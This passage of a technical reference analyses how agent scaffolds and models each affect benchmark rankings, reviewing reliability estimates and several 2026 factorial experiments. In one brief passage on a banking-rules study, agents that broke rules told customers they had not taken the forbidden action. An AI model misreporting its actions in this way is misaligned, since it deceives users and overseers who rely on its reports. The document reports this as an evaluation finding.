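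Some models score very differently in different scaffolds. CORE-Bench Hard asks agents to reproduce the results of 45 scientific papers from their code. According to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, that model scored 33.3% in the generalist scaffold and 42.2% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold built for the benchmark. The page *Claude Code* lists a score of 77.8% for the same model in that scaffold, more than 44 points above its generalist score. According to Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025), an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, submitted the Claude Code result after the team had published its first results for Opus 4.5.

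The order of the models also seems to have changed. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored highest, followed by Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. The page *CORE-Agent* lists Opus 4.1 first and the other three in the same order. If that list is sorted by score, as the Claude Code list is, Opus 4.1 fell from first in CORE-Agent to last in Claude Code, which reversed the order of three of the six pairs of models. Opus 4.1 finished only two tasks behind Sonnet 4 in Claude Code, so that reversal could be noise, but it finished 16 tasks behind Opus 4.5.

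Kapoor and colleagues tested models on Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites. They found that Claude models did better in Browser-Use, a scaffold that automates a browser, and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

### The reliability of a model ranking

Suppose every model attempts the same $N$ tasks in the same $S$ scaffolds. The reliability of the resulting model ranking is

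$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{S} + \dfrac{\sigma_{\alpha t}^2}{N} + \dfrac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{NS}}.$$

| Term | Source of variation | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_\alpha^2$ | Lasting differences between models (the signal) | |
| $\sigma_\gamma^2/S$ | Good and bad fits between models and scaffolds | More scaffolds |
| $\sigma_{\alpha t}^2/N$ | Models' strengths on particular tasks | More tasks |
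| $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/(NS)$ | Run noise, and fits specific to one model, scaffold and task | More tasks or more scaffolds |

The scaffold's main effect raises or lowers every model's score equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. This is true only if all the models ran in the same scaffolds. If some combinations of model and scaffold are missing, a model that ran only in a good scaffold keeps that advantage unless the analyst adjusts for it.

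As the number of tasks grows without bound, the last two terms vanish and the reliability approaches a ceiling:

$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2/S}.$$

If the model variance and the model-by-scaffold variance are equal, say both 1, the ceiling is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 with one scaffold and 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 0.67 with two. The last column of the table gives the share of model pairs that would be in the same order as in an average over all scaffolds, assuming both kinds of effect are normally distributed.

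| Scaffolds | Ceiling | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 90% |

Even a benchmark of modest size can be close to its maximum reliability. Suppose $\sigma_{\alpha t}^2$ is also 1 and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is 3.3, the value the paper uses for effects in log-odds. Fifty tasks in two scaffolds then give a reliability of 0.64, and doubling the number of tasks raises it only to 0.66. Using 33 tasks in three scaffolds gives 0.72, with about the same 100 attempts per model as the first design.

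In a ranking of systems, the scaffold's main effect and its interaction with the model both count as signal. All the remaining error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so the ceiling is 1.

### Estimates for nine benchmarks

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates these variances separately for each benchmark. The table's last column gives the number of independent checks on whether model and scaffold effects are additive, calculated from the paper's counts of models, scaffolds and filled cells.

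| Benchmark | Ranking of systems | Ranking of models | Ranking of models, unlimited tasks | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 20 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 18 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 5 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 17 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 1 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0 |
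| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 12 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 11 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 9 |

Across the benchmarks, the best estimates of reliability range from 0.935 to 0.994 for system rankings and from 0.148 to 0.841 for model rankings. These ranges are differences between benchmarks, not margins of error. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline.

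The paper also estimates an "inter-scaffold reliability", the correlation between models' scores in two randomly chosen scaffolds on the same tasks. It ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). Under the bell-curve assumption, two scaffolds would put about 55% of model pairs in the same order on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 50–70%) and about 82% on CORE-Bench Hard (72–90%). Agreement by chance would be 50%.

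The ranges for model rankings and for inter-scaffold reliability are almost the same because they come from similar formulas. The published variance shares reproduce the model reliabilities only with $S = 1$, which gives the two formulas the same denominator. The formulas then differ only in whether a model's strengths on particular tasks count as signal. The two ranges are therefore nearly the same finding, and their agreement adds little evidence.

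The model columns therefore describe a ranking from a single scaffold. If the variances stayed the same, running every model in two scaffolds would raise the ceiling from 0.153 to 0.27 on Online Mind2Web and from 0.552 to 0.71 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. Four benchmarks, rather than two, would then have ceilings above 0.75.

Using more benchmarks also helps when ranking models across many kinds of work. The paper projects that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. This averages out the advantage a model gets from suiting one particular benchmark, but not the advantage it gets from suiting a scaffold that every benchmark uses.

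### Two or three scaffolds, mostly run once

The estimates for some benchmarks rest on very little data. On USACO, a set of programming competition problems, 13 models cover 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. An additive fit needs 14 parameters, one for each model and one for the difference between scaffolds, so it matches the 14 scores exactly. The data therefore can't show how much of a model's score would carry over to the other scaffold.

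Two of the paper's alternative fits omit the priors, and they give opposite ceilings for USACO. The logistic fit attributes none of the variation to models and 10% to the interaction, which implies a ceiling of 0. The linear fit attributes 6% to models and none to the interaction, which implies a ceiling of 1. The published 0.377 lies between them largely because of the prior. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified Mini is only slightly more reliable, with one check.

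Online Mind2Web has more overlap, since ten of its 13 models ran in both scaffolds, but it still compares only two, Browser-Use and SeeAct, which work in very different ways. Rankings from two browser-automation scaffolds might agree much more closely, in which case the estimate of 0.151 would be far too low for them. The wide interval reflects some of this uncertainty, but no statistical method can show whether two scaffolds are typical of the rest. The paper acknowledges that its data do not support causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another.

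Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run for most systems, which causes a different error. Ordinary run noise varies from task to task, so it is correctly included in $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. But a disturbance that affects a whole run looks like an interaction between model and scaffold, which makes model rankings seem less reliable than they are and system rankings seem more reliable than they are.

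The provider Together AI switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version of the model without changing the name. Rate limits can make an agent fail silently, and the leaderboard then records these failures as wrong answers.

A faulty scaffold can have the same effect. Kapoor and colleagues discarded their results for the few-shot scaffold on τ-bench Airline after discovering that its worked examples included tasks from the test. The dataset in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* still lists a few-shot scaffold for this benchmark. If the dataset includes the discarded runs, some of the estimated interaction may reflect how well each model copied the answers.

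Reliability also depends on which models are ranked. If the models' effects were half as spread out, $\sigma_\alpha^2$ would fall to a quarter of its value, and the one-scaffold ceiling in the invented example would drop from 0.5 to 0.2. This helps explain how CORE-Bench Hard can have the highest inter-scaffold reliability even though three of six pairs of Claude models apparently swapped places. The reliability estimate covers 34 models, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Opus 4.5, and most pairs of them are further apart than the four Claude models are from each other.

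### A finding that seems to disagree

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that changing the scaffold affects absolute scores but preserves rankings. The study, which aims to save money by running fewer tasks, uses Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It proposes keeping only tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks.

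To test the effect of a new scaffold, Ndzomga set aside all the systems that used one scaffold and chose tasks based on the other systems' results. Ndzomga then ranked the set-aside systems by their scores on the chosen tasks and compared this ranking with the one from their full scores. The rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 means an identical order, and about 90% of pairs of systems were in the right order. Predictions of the full scores were much worse, with an R-squared of 0.65. These figures use the best selection method for each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods, the rank correlation falls to 0.87 and R-squared to 0.50.

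This test never compares a model's rank in one scaffold with its rank in another. Suppose model A beats model B by 20 points in scaffold 1 and loses by 20 in scaffold 2. When scaffold 2 is set aside, B leads on the full benchmark in that scaffold and would probably lead on the chosen tasks too. The test would count this as a success, even though changing the scaffold reversed the ranking.

On Online Mind2Web, Ndzomga's rule achieves a rank correlation of 0.909 with one scaffold held out, so 95 tasks can stand in for all 300 when ranking systems. Yet the estimated correlation between models' scores in different scaffolds is 0.151, which makes a model's rank in Browser-Use a poor predictor of its rank in SeeAct.

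Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the chosen tasks are part of the full benchmark. On τ-bench Airline, the rule keeps 28 of 50 tasks. If all the systems were equally good and differed only by luck, their scores on those 28 tasks would still correlate with their full scores at about 0.75.

Ndzomga's result is therefore consistent with the high reliability of system rankings, but it does not bear on the low reliability of model rankings. In the appendix, Ndzomga makes the stronger argument that the order of the models also tends to hold in a new scaffold. Ndzomga describes a new scaffold as stretching and shifting all the scores, plus an error for each model, so the order holds as long as the errors are small. Those errors are the interactions in the equation for a cell's score, and the test does not measure their size.

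The appendix also includes a plausible argument that few scaffolds could lift a weak model past a much stronger one. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Bulut attributes 88% of the variance to models and 4% to model-scaffold pairs. These shares would imply a one-scaffold ceiling of about 0.96, though developers chose which pairs to submit.

A direct test would run the same models on the same tasks in two or more scaffolds, rank the models in each scaffold, and repeat the runs to measure how much the order changes by chance. It should report results separately for models of similar ability, since people usually care about those comparisons.

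### Rankings and capability thresholds

A safety policy may require extra safeguards once a model scores above some threshold. A reliable ranking is not enough to apply such a policy, because a scaffold that adds 15 points to every model keeps their order but can push several of them above the threshold. On CORE-Bench Hard, Opus 4.5 would exceed a 50% threshold in Claude Code but not in either of the other two scaffolds.

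Generalizability theory has a separate coefficient for absolute scores. Its error includes all the error in the formula for rankings, plus the scaffolds' main effects, task difficulty and the interaction between tasks and scaffolds. If the scaffolds' main effects also have a variance of 1 in the invented example, the ceiling falls from 0.67 to 0.5 with two scaffolds and from 0.5 to 0.33 with one.

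*Agent Evaluation Reliability* finds that absolute scores are less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliability near zero on several. The lowest values may be too low because the model is fitted to raw outcomes of 0 or 1, while the prior for the spread of scaffold effects has a scale of 2.5. Two or three scaffolds provide too little data to correct such a wide prior. On CORE-Bench Hard, the published variance shares imply an absolute reliability of about 0.15 for one scaffold with the prior and 0.43 without it. Even 0.43 is well below the 0.73 that the fit without priors gives for rankings, so the main conclusion holds.

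Ndzomga likewise advises against using the shortened benchmarks for claims about absolute capability. When testing whether a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, its score with the best scaffold matters more than its average across scaffolds, so even a perfectly reliable average would not be enough. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points, and running more tasks in CORE-Agent would not have revealed this gain.

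## Experiments that run every model in every scaffold

To find a performance gap between scaffolds, researchers must run one model in several of them, and to learn whether other models share the gap, they must run those models in the same scaffolds. A full factorial design, which runs every model in every scaffold, does both. Because every pair is tested, an analyst can calculate the main effects from simple averages, without relying on chains of shared scaffolds or assuming that the effects add. The researchers also choose the pairs, so developers can't leave out a model and scaffold that work badly together.

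The largest experiment of this kind, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), ran ten models in seven scaffolds on office and programming tasks. One of the latest, *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), tested whether agents in a simulated bank follow the bank's rules of conduct. The table lists these two and four others from 2026.

| Experiment | Models × scaffolds | Tasks | Attempts per task in each cell |
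|---|---|---|---|
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | 3 × 3 | 100 from SWE-bench Verified | 2 |
| Starace | 5 × 3 | 139 from GAIA | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 × 5 | 107 medical tasks | 3 |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 × 7 | 274 general tasks | 1 |
| *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* | 2 × 3 | 50 command-line tasks | 1 |
| Huyut | 4 × 5 | 156 banking cases | 1 |

### A grid in which the scaffold accounts for 88%

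*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* used three models with nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). The three scaffolds are deliberately different configurations of one program. The minimal one sends the model its whole history and never retries a failed tool call. The improved one summarises old steps, retrieves the relevant ones and retries after temporary failures. The full one also runs self-checks, detects repeated actions and can return to earlier states. Each score below is the average percentage of tasks solved over two runs.

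| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The scaffolds' averages span 10 points, and the models' averages span less than 2. The scaffold accounts for 88% of the variation between cells, the model for 3%, and the interaction between them for 9%. These shares come from squaring the main effects and interactions and summing each over the nine cells.

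The paper presents this as support for its "Binding Constraint Thesis", which holds that on long tasks, and among models of comparable ability, scores often vary at least as much with the scaffold as with the model. The grid fits the thesis, but the choice of systems favored that result. Selecting models with equal leaderboard scores keeps the model's share of the variation small, and including a deliberately minimal scaffold makes the scaffold's share large. Without the minimal scaffold, the scaffold's share falls to 71% and the interaction's rises to 25%. The paper also acknowledges that "comparable" has no firm definition, since the leaderboard scores used to match the models depend on scaffolds too.

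The paper also counts six ranking reversals among nine comparisons (three pairs of models, each compared across three pairs of scaffolds). Three of the six depend on a half-point gap, either GLM-5.1's lead over Kimi K2.6 in the minimal scaffold or Kimi K2.6's lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved one. With 100 tasks and two runs, half a point is one outcome in 200. In the first run, both pairs of models tied in those scaffolds and only three reversals occurred, while the second run had all six.

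The appendix gives both runs of every cell, and the two scores are surprisingly close, never differing by more than 1 point. Bjarnason and colleagues' median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 3.4 points on 100 tasks. At that level of noise, two runs would land within a point of each other about a quarter of the time, and all nine pairs would do so less than once in 100,000 experiments. Even if every system had varied as little as the least variable one in that study, the chance would be about one in 500. The paper calls these the two "final" runs and doesn't explain why they agree so closely.

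The noise in this grid may therefore be larger than it looks. Noise of the usual size would usually produce more interaction between model and scaffold, and larger differences between models, than the grid contains. But the scaffold's effect is too large for noise to explain. The full configuration beat the minimal one by 8.5 points with two models and by 13 with the third.

### What the ratio of 7.8 compares

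The paper's headline number is 7.8, the ratio of two average variances. The variance of a model's scores across scaffolds averages 18.48 over the three models, and the variance of a scaffold's scores across models averages 2.37 over the scaffolds.

This looks like a comparison of the scaffolds' effects with the models' effects. Wang and colleagues prove that both averages also contain the interaction. For a fixed model $m$, the average score over all scaffolds is $\mu + \alpha_m$, because a model's interactions sum to zero. Its score in scaffold $h$ therefore departs from its own average by $\beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$. With $M$ models and $S$ scaffolds, the average variance across scaffolds is

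$$\overline{HV} = \frac{1}{MS}\sum_{m,h}(\beta_h + \gamma_{mh})^2 = \frac{1}{S}\sum_h \beta_h^2 + \frac{1}{MS}\sum_{m,h}\gamma_{mh}^2.$$

Expanding the square also produces the products $2\beta_h\gamma_{mh}$, but these cancel because each scaffold's interactions sum to zero over the models. Exchanging the roles of model and scaffold gives

$$\overline{MV} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \alpha_m^2 + \frac{1}{MS}\sum_{m,h}\gamma_{mh}^2.$$

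The interaction term adds the same amount to the variation across scaffolds as to the variation across models, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Scores therefore vary more across scaffolds than across models exactly when the scaffolds' average squared main effect is larger than the models'.

The ratio can be misleading, as the first invented grid in this reference shows. Model A scored 60 in both scaffolds, and model B scored 70 and 30. The main effects are 5 points for models and 10 for scaffolds, and each interaction is 10 points in size. The variance across scaffolds is 0 for model A and 400 for model B, an average of 200, which equals $10^2 + 10^2$. The variance across models is 25 in one scaffold and 225 in the other, an average of 125, which equals $5^2 + 10^2$. The ratio of the first average to the second is only 1.6, although the squared main effect is four times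 as large for scaffolds as for models, because both averages include the squared interaction.

Adding the same interaction term to the numerator and denominator pulls the ratio towards 1. In the 3-by-3 experiment, about three quarters of the "model variance" of 2.37 is interaction, and the main effects alone have a ratio of about 30. A ratio close to 1 is especially hard to interpret because it can mean either that the main effects are equally large or that the interaction is much larger than both. Reporting the model, scaffold and interaction shares separately avoids this problem.

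### A grid in which the model accounts for 58%

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw, Codex and Claude Code. They served every model from their own machines so that no outside provider could change it between runs. Each attempt had a one-hour limit. The table gives each source's share of the variation in scores within each of the four task groups.

| | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Run noise | Scaffold variance / model variance |
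|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% | 0.18 |
| Facts in long records | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% | 0.64 |
| Data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% | 0.47 |
| Browser work | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% | 0.23 |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% | |

On average, the model accounts for 58%, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and run noise for 18%. The last column gives the same ratio that was 7.8 in the 3-by-3 experiment. Here it is below 1 for all four kinds of task, so changing the model moved scores more than changing the scaffold did.

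These results do not refute the Binding Constraint Thesis, because Wang and colleagues did not choose models of equal ability. If the calculation leaves out two models and includes only the three in their main comparison, the ratio for long records rises from 0.64 to 1.45, which reverses the answer. The tasks, scaffolds and runs are the same in both calculations.

Readers can also use the three runs per cell to estimate how much of the interaction is noise. Wang and colleagues calculate the interaction from cell averages, and an average of three runs still contains some noise. The 25 cells provide 50 independent comparisons between repeated runs (two per cell), and the interaction has 16 free values, (5 − 1) × (5 − 1). Noise alone would therefore add about 16/50 of the run-noise share to the interaction, which is 5.8 of the 11.9 percentage points, or about half.

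By the same reasoning, noise adds about 1.5 points to the scaffold's share. Wang and colleagues say that the scaffold and its interaction with the model account for about a quarter of the variation, but after subtracting noise the figure is closer to 17%. For data workflows, noise explains nearly all of the apparent interaction. For the other three kinds of task, the interaction is 2.5 to 3.7 times as large as noise would produce, so some models do work better with some scaffolds than with others.

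No system averaged more than 0.16 out of 1 on clinical calculations, so the model's 73% share there corresponds to small differences in score. The rankings of scaffolds are also uncertain. The leading scaffold was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only two of the 20 combinations of a model and a kind of task, and in both it was Claude Code with GPT-OSS-120B.

In these records, scaffolds often seem to change a score by changing whether the agent answers at all. Wang and colleagues compared scaffolds on the calculation and long-record tasks that every scaffold had answered. For eight of the ten combinations of model and task type, average scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 between scaffolds. The share of tasks answered differed by as much as 0.54. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, ZeroClaw ran out of time on 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations, while Codex and Claude Code usually produced an answer.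 Tasks that every scaffold answered are probably easier than the rest, so this comparison may hide some differences in answer quality.

### Looking for interactions in single runs

Yao and colleagues ran each model only once in each scaffold, so they could not measure noise directly. They split each task into parts with fixed weights, gave credit for every part completed, and set the score to zero if the agent broke a safety rule. For nine of the ten models, each model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points.

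Noise cannot plausibly explain the gap for Qwen3.8-27B, since the other nine models averaged within about 1 point of each other in those two scaffolds. The gap arose partly because Qwen kept trying to call a file-reading tool that Goose does not have, while other models read the files through the command line. But Yao and colleagues found such calls in only 33 of 261 runs, so they cannot account for most of the gap. In other failures, Qwen worked out the key decisions but never wrote the required files.

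Across the whole grid, the model accounts for 51% of the variation in scores and the scaffold for 11%. The remaining 38% is a mix of interaction and noise, and most of it comes from Qwen3.8-27B. Among the eight strongest models, a standard deviation of about 1.9 points between runs would account for all the variation that the main effects don't explain. Typical noise on SWE-bench Verified, scaled to 274 tasks, would be about 2.0 points. Partial credit may make these scores less noisy than that, but there is little sign of a general interaction among the strong models.

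Noise also weakens the finding that no scaffold is best for every model. Six of the seven scaffolds came first for at least one model, but nine of the ten winners led by less than 2 points, and luck alone would spread such narrow wins across several scaffolds. There is stronger evidence that the seventh scaffold, Nanobot, is worse than the others. It came last for six of the ten models, and if all seven scaffolds were equally good, the chance of any of them coming last that often would be below 1%.

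Yao and colleagues tested more directly whether matching scaffolds to models improves results. They used some of the tasks to choose one scaffold for all models and, separately, a scaffold for each model, then compared the two policies on the remaining tasks. Choosing a scaffold for each model changed the average score by at most 0.14 points in either direction, but raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points. That share rose in all 20 repetitions of the test, but the repetitions reused the same runs, so they are not independent.

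Huyut ran a formal test for interaction between model and scaffold. Four models each handled 156 customer requests in five scaffolds. One scaffold looks up all the facts in advance and asks the model for a single decision. Another is a plain tool loop. The other three vary that loop. In one, the model has to search for the bank's policy; in another, it also receives a long customer history; in the last, a second copy of the model reviews every action. The score is the percentage of cases in which the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden.

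| Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 82.1 (policy search) | 93.6 (reviewer) | 11.5 | < 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 84.6 (plain loop) | 92.9 (reviewer) | 8.3 | 0.003 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.7 (policy search) | 93.6 (advance look-up) | 3.8 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 87.8 (policy search or long history) | 89.7 (reviewer) | 1.9 | 0.92 |

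The last column shows a significant scaffold effect for the first two models and not for the others, but this does not establish that the effects differ between models. The interaction test, which tests for such a difference directly, gave p = 0.07. If every model responded to the scaffolds in the same way, results at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Huyut rightly calls the evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive".

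The experiment had little power to detect a moderate interaction. Except when they had to search for the policy, agents were almost always right on seven of the eleven types of rule, so scaffolds had little room to differ there. The 156 cases also cover only 39 situations, each written in two wordings, with and without pressure from the customer. Huyut's test accounts for all the systems facing the same cases, but not for the similarity between versions of one situation, so the true p-value may be higher.

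The measured effect of a scaffold can also depend on what the grader reads. Huyut scored the actions that agents had carried out. In 26% of the violations, two language-model judges agreed that the agent had told the customer it had not taken the forbidden action. The figure was 41% in the scaffold that looks everything up in advance, so a grader that read only the conversation would have overrated that scaffold most.

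### Unequal tools and a software defect

Even when an experiment runs every model in every scaffold, runs of the same model may differ in more than the scaffold. Starace published hypotheses and an analysis plan before collecting data, then compared three scaffolds on GAIA: ReAct, Planner-Actor-Rater and Planner-then-executor. ReAct is the simple loop described earlier. Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work between a planner, an actor with tools and a rater that decides whether the answer is finished. Planner-then-executor writes a plan and then follows it.

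Starace predicted that at least one model's scores on GAIA's easiest questions would differ by at least 10 points between scaffolds, and Claude Haiku 4.5's differed by 23. Starace also predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold. That prediction failed on the harder Level 2 questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 had the widest gap, at 28 points, though the size of that gap depends on how the analyst treats a software defect.

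Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that the company's software library could not read. This defect ended 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two structured scaffolds. ReAct used a different web tool and had no such failures. The table shows Opus 4.7's accuracy on Level 2 questions under two ways of handling the affected attempts.

| Affected attempts | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap |
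|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14 points |
| Left out | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points |

Counting the affected attempts as wrong penalizes the scaffolds for a fault in a library. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the other attempts. They would probably have succeeded less often, because the error tended to occur after the software had trimmed web addresses from a long conversation, and long conversations usually mean hard questions. The true gap is likely between 14 and 28 points. On the Level 1 questions, where ReAct was Opus 4.7's best scaffold, leaving out the affected attempts shrinks the gap from 13 points to 3.

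The scaffolds also had different tools, contrary to the plan. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Opus 4.7's gap on the harder questions therefore combines the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Starace also found that ReAct averaged 22 tool calls on those questions, against 9 and 6 in the other scaffolds. This difference combines the same two effects, since a browser may need several calls to do what one search does.

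Comparing only the two structured scaffolds avoids this problem because their tools were identical. Opus 4.7's two scores were within 5 points of each other. Haiku 4.5 scored 20 points lower in planner-then-executor than in Planner-Actor-Rater, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher. The two models' changes therefore differ by 31 points even with the affected attempts counted as wrong, and by more if they are excluded. This is much better evidence of an interaction between model and scaffold than any comparison with ReAct.

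Starace also turned off reasoning mode for all the models to save money, although the plan had called for it to be on. A model that reasons before each step might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan, so the gaps may not hold when people run these models the way they normally do.

### Counting tokens

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, each with two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. Pass rates ranged from 38% to 50%, and changing the scaffold while keeping the same model changed the pass rate by at most 8 percentage points. The paper's breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer successes for four of the six combinations, which would make the largest difference 10 points. With one attempt at each of 50 tasks, either difference could be due to chance.

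The paper's main result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with both models. That factor is hard to believe, because the reported totals imply that Goose used only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn, against roughly 26,000 for OpenCode. A scaffold normally resends its instructions, its tool list and the conversation so far on every turn, which together take more than a few hundred tokens. The researchers took Goose's total from a different field than the one they used for the other scaffolds. They say token accounting may contribute to the difference but still consider the ratio robust.

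Other data suggest that the 40-fold difference comes mostly from how tokens were counted. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, OpenCode used an average of 331,000 tokens per task and Goose 249,000, a factor of 1.3. The tasks, models and versions were different, but probably not enough to explain the gap between 1.3 and 40. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* counted tokens in the same way for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, and their token use differed by a factor of only 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other.

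Scaffolds still differ more in cost than in score. Wang and colleagues routed every request through a program that logged its token use. For a given model and kind of task, token use typically differed by a factor of 2.6 between scaffolds. In the grid by Yao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol used 11 times as many tokens in Nanobot as in Goose and scored 5 points lower. Running it in Nanobot cost only 3.5 times as much, partly because providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed.

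Spending more did not reliably produce better answers in Starace's experiment either. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in planner-then-executor was both the most accurate system, at 86%, and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. The most expensive was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Planner-Actor-Rater, at $1.20 per correct answer, although that figure includes spending on attempts that the software defect ended.

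### Why "which matters more" has no general answer

The next table compares all six grids on the same terms, with shares calculated from the published scores where the researchers did not report them. The last column includes run noise, which only Wang and colleagues' design measures convincingly.

| Experiment | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | 3% | 88% | 9% |
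| Huyut | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Yao and colleagues | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Wang and colleagues | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| Starace, harder questions, affected attempts counted as wrong | 89% | 4% | 7% |

The model's share ranges from 3% to 89%. Some of this spread comes from noise and differences in tasks, but the choice of models and scaffolds alone could produce a spread this wide. As on the public leaderboards, including a single very weak model can greatly raise the model's share.

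The grid by Yao and colleagues is large enough to show this with real scores. Each row of the next table uses a different part of the grid.

| Part of the grid | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models, all seven scaffolds | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Without those two models and Nanobot | 45% | 5% | 51% |
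| GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Codex and Nanobot | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B in OpenCode, OpenClaw and Hermes | 99% | under 1% | 1% |

The last two rows are hand-picked to show that the shares depend on which models and scaffolds are tested. Three models with nearly equal averages, run in scaffolds that include a poor one, give almost the same shares as the 3-by-3 experiment on SWE-bench. Three unequal models in three similar scaffolds give the opposite result. Both grids come from the same set of runs, with the same tasks and scoring rules, so a researcher who tested only one of them could have reported either conclusion in good faith, depending on the grid.

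Starace's data are just as sensitive to defensible choices in the analysis. Leaving out the attempts affected by a software defect raises the scaffold's share of the variation on the harder questions from 4% to 13%, with the model accounting for 75%. If Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, is also dropped, the scaffold's share rises to 54% and the model's falls to 24%.

A general estimate of how much the model and the scaffold each affect results would need a random sample of both from a well-defined population. One could list every model on sale on a given day, but nobody has such a list for scaffolds, and anyone can write a new one in an afternoon, at any level of quality or complexity. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* acknowledges that its scaffold variance depends on which configurations an evaluator samples, and that the field has no agreed way to measure how different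 two configurations are.

Whether the model or the scaffold matters more can be answered for a specific set of options. For a team choosing between GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and between Claude Code and Nanobot, the grid by Yao and colleagues shows that changing the model moves the score by 1 point or less, while changing the scaffold moves it by 4 to 5 points. If the options are instead Gemma-4-31B and Luna, run in Claude Code or Hermes, changing the model moves the score by 8 to 11 points and changing the scaffold moves it by less than 2.

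## Switching single parts of a scaffold on and off

A full grid can show that a model scores higher in one scaffold than in another, but not why. In the grid by Yao and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B scored 39 points higher in OpenCode than in Goose. The two products have different prompts, tools, retry rules, limits and ways of handling long histories, so the 39 points are the combined effect of all these differences on one model and one set of tasks. An engineer who wanted to improve Goose would still have to find out which part to change.

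During the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, Claude Code updated automatically from version 2.1.267 to 2.1.270. They used the same version for all of a given model's runs, so the updates can't distort a comparison of scaffolds for a single model. But different models may have run in different versions, which could make Claude Code look better suited to one model than to another.

### Missing answer options

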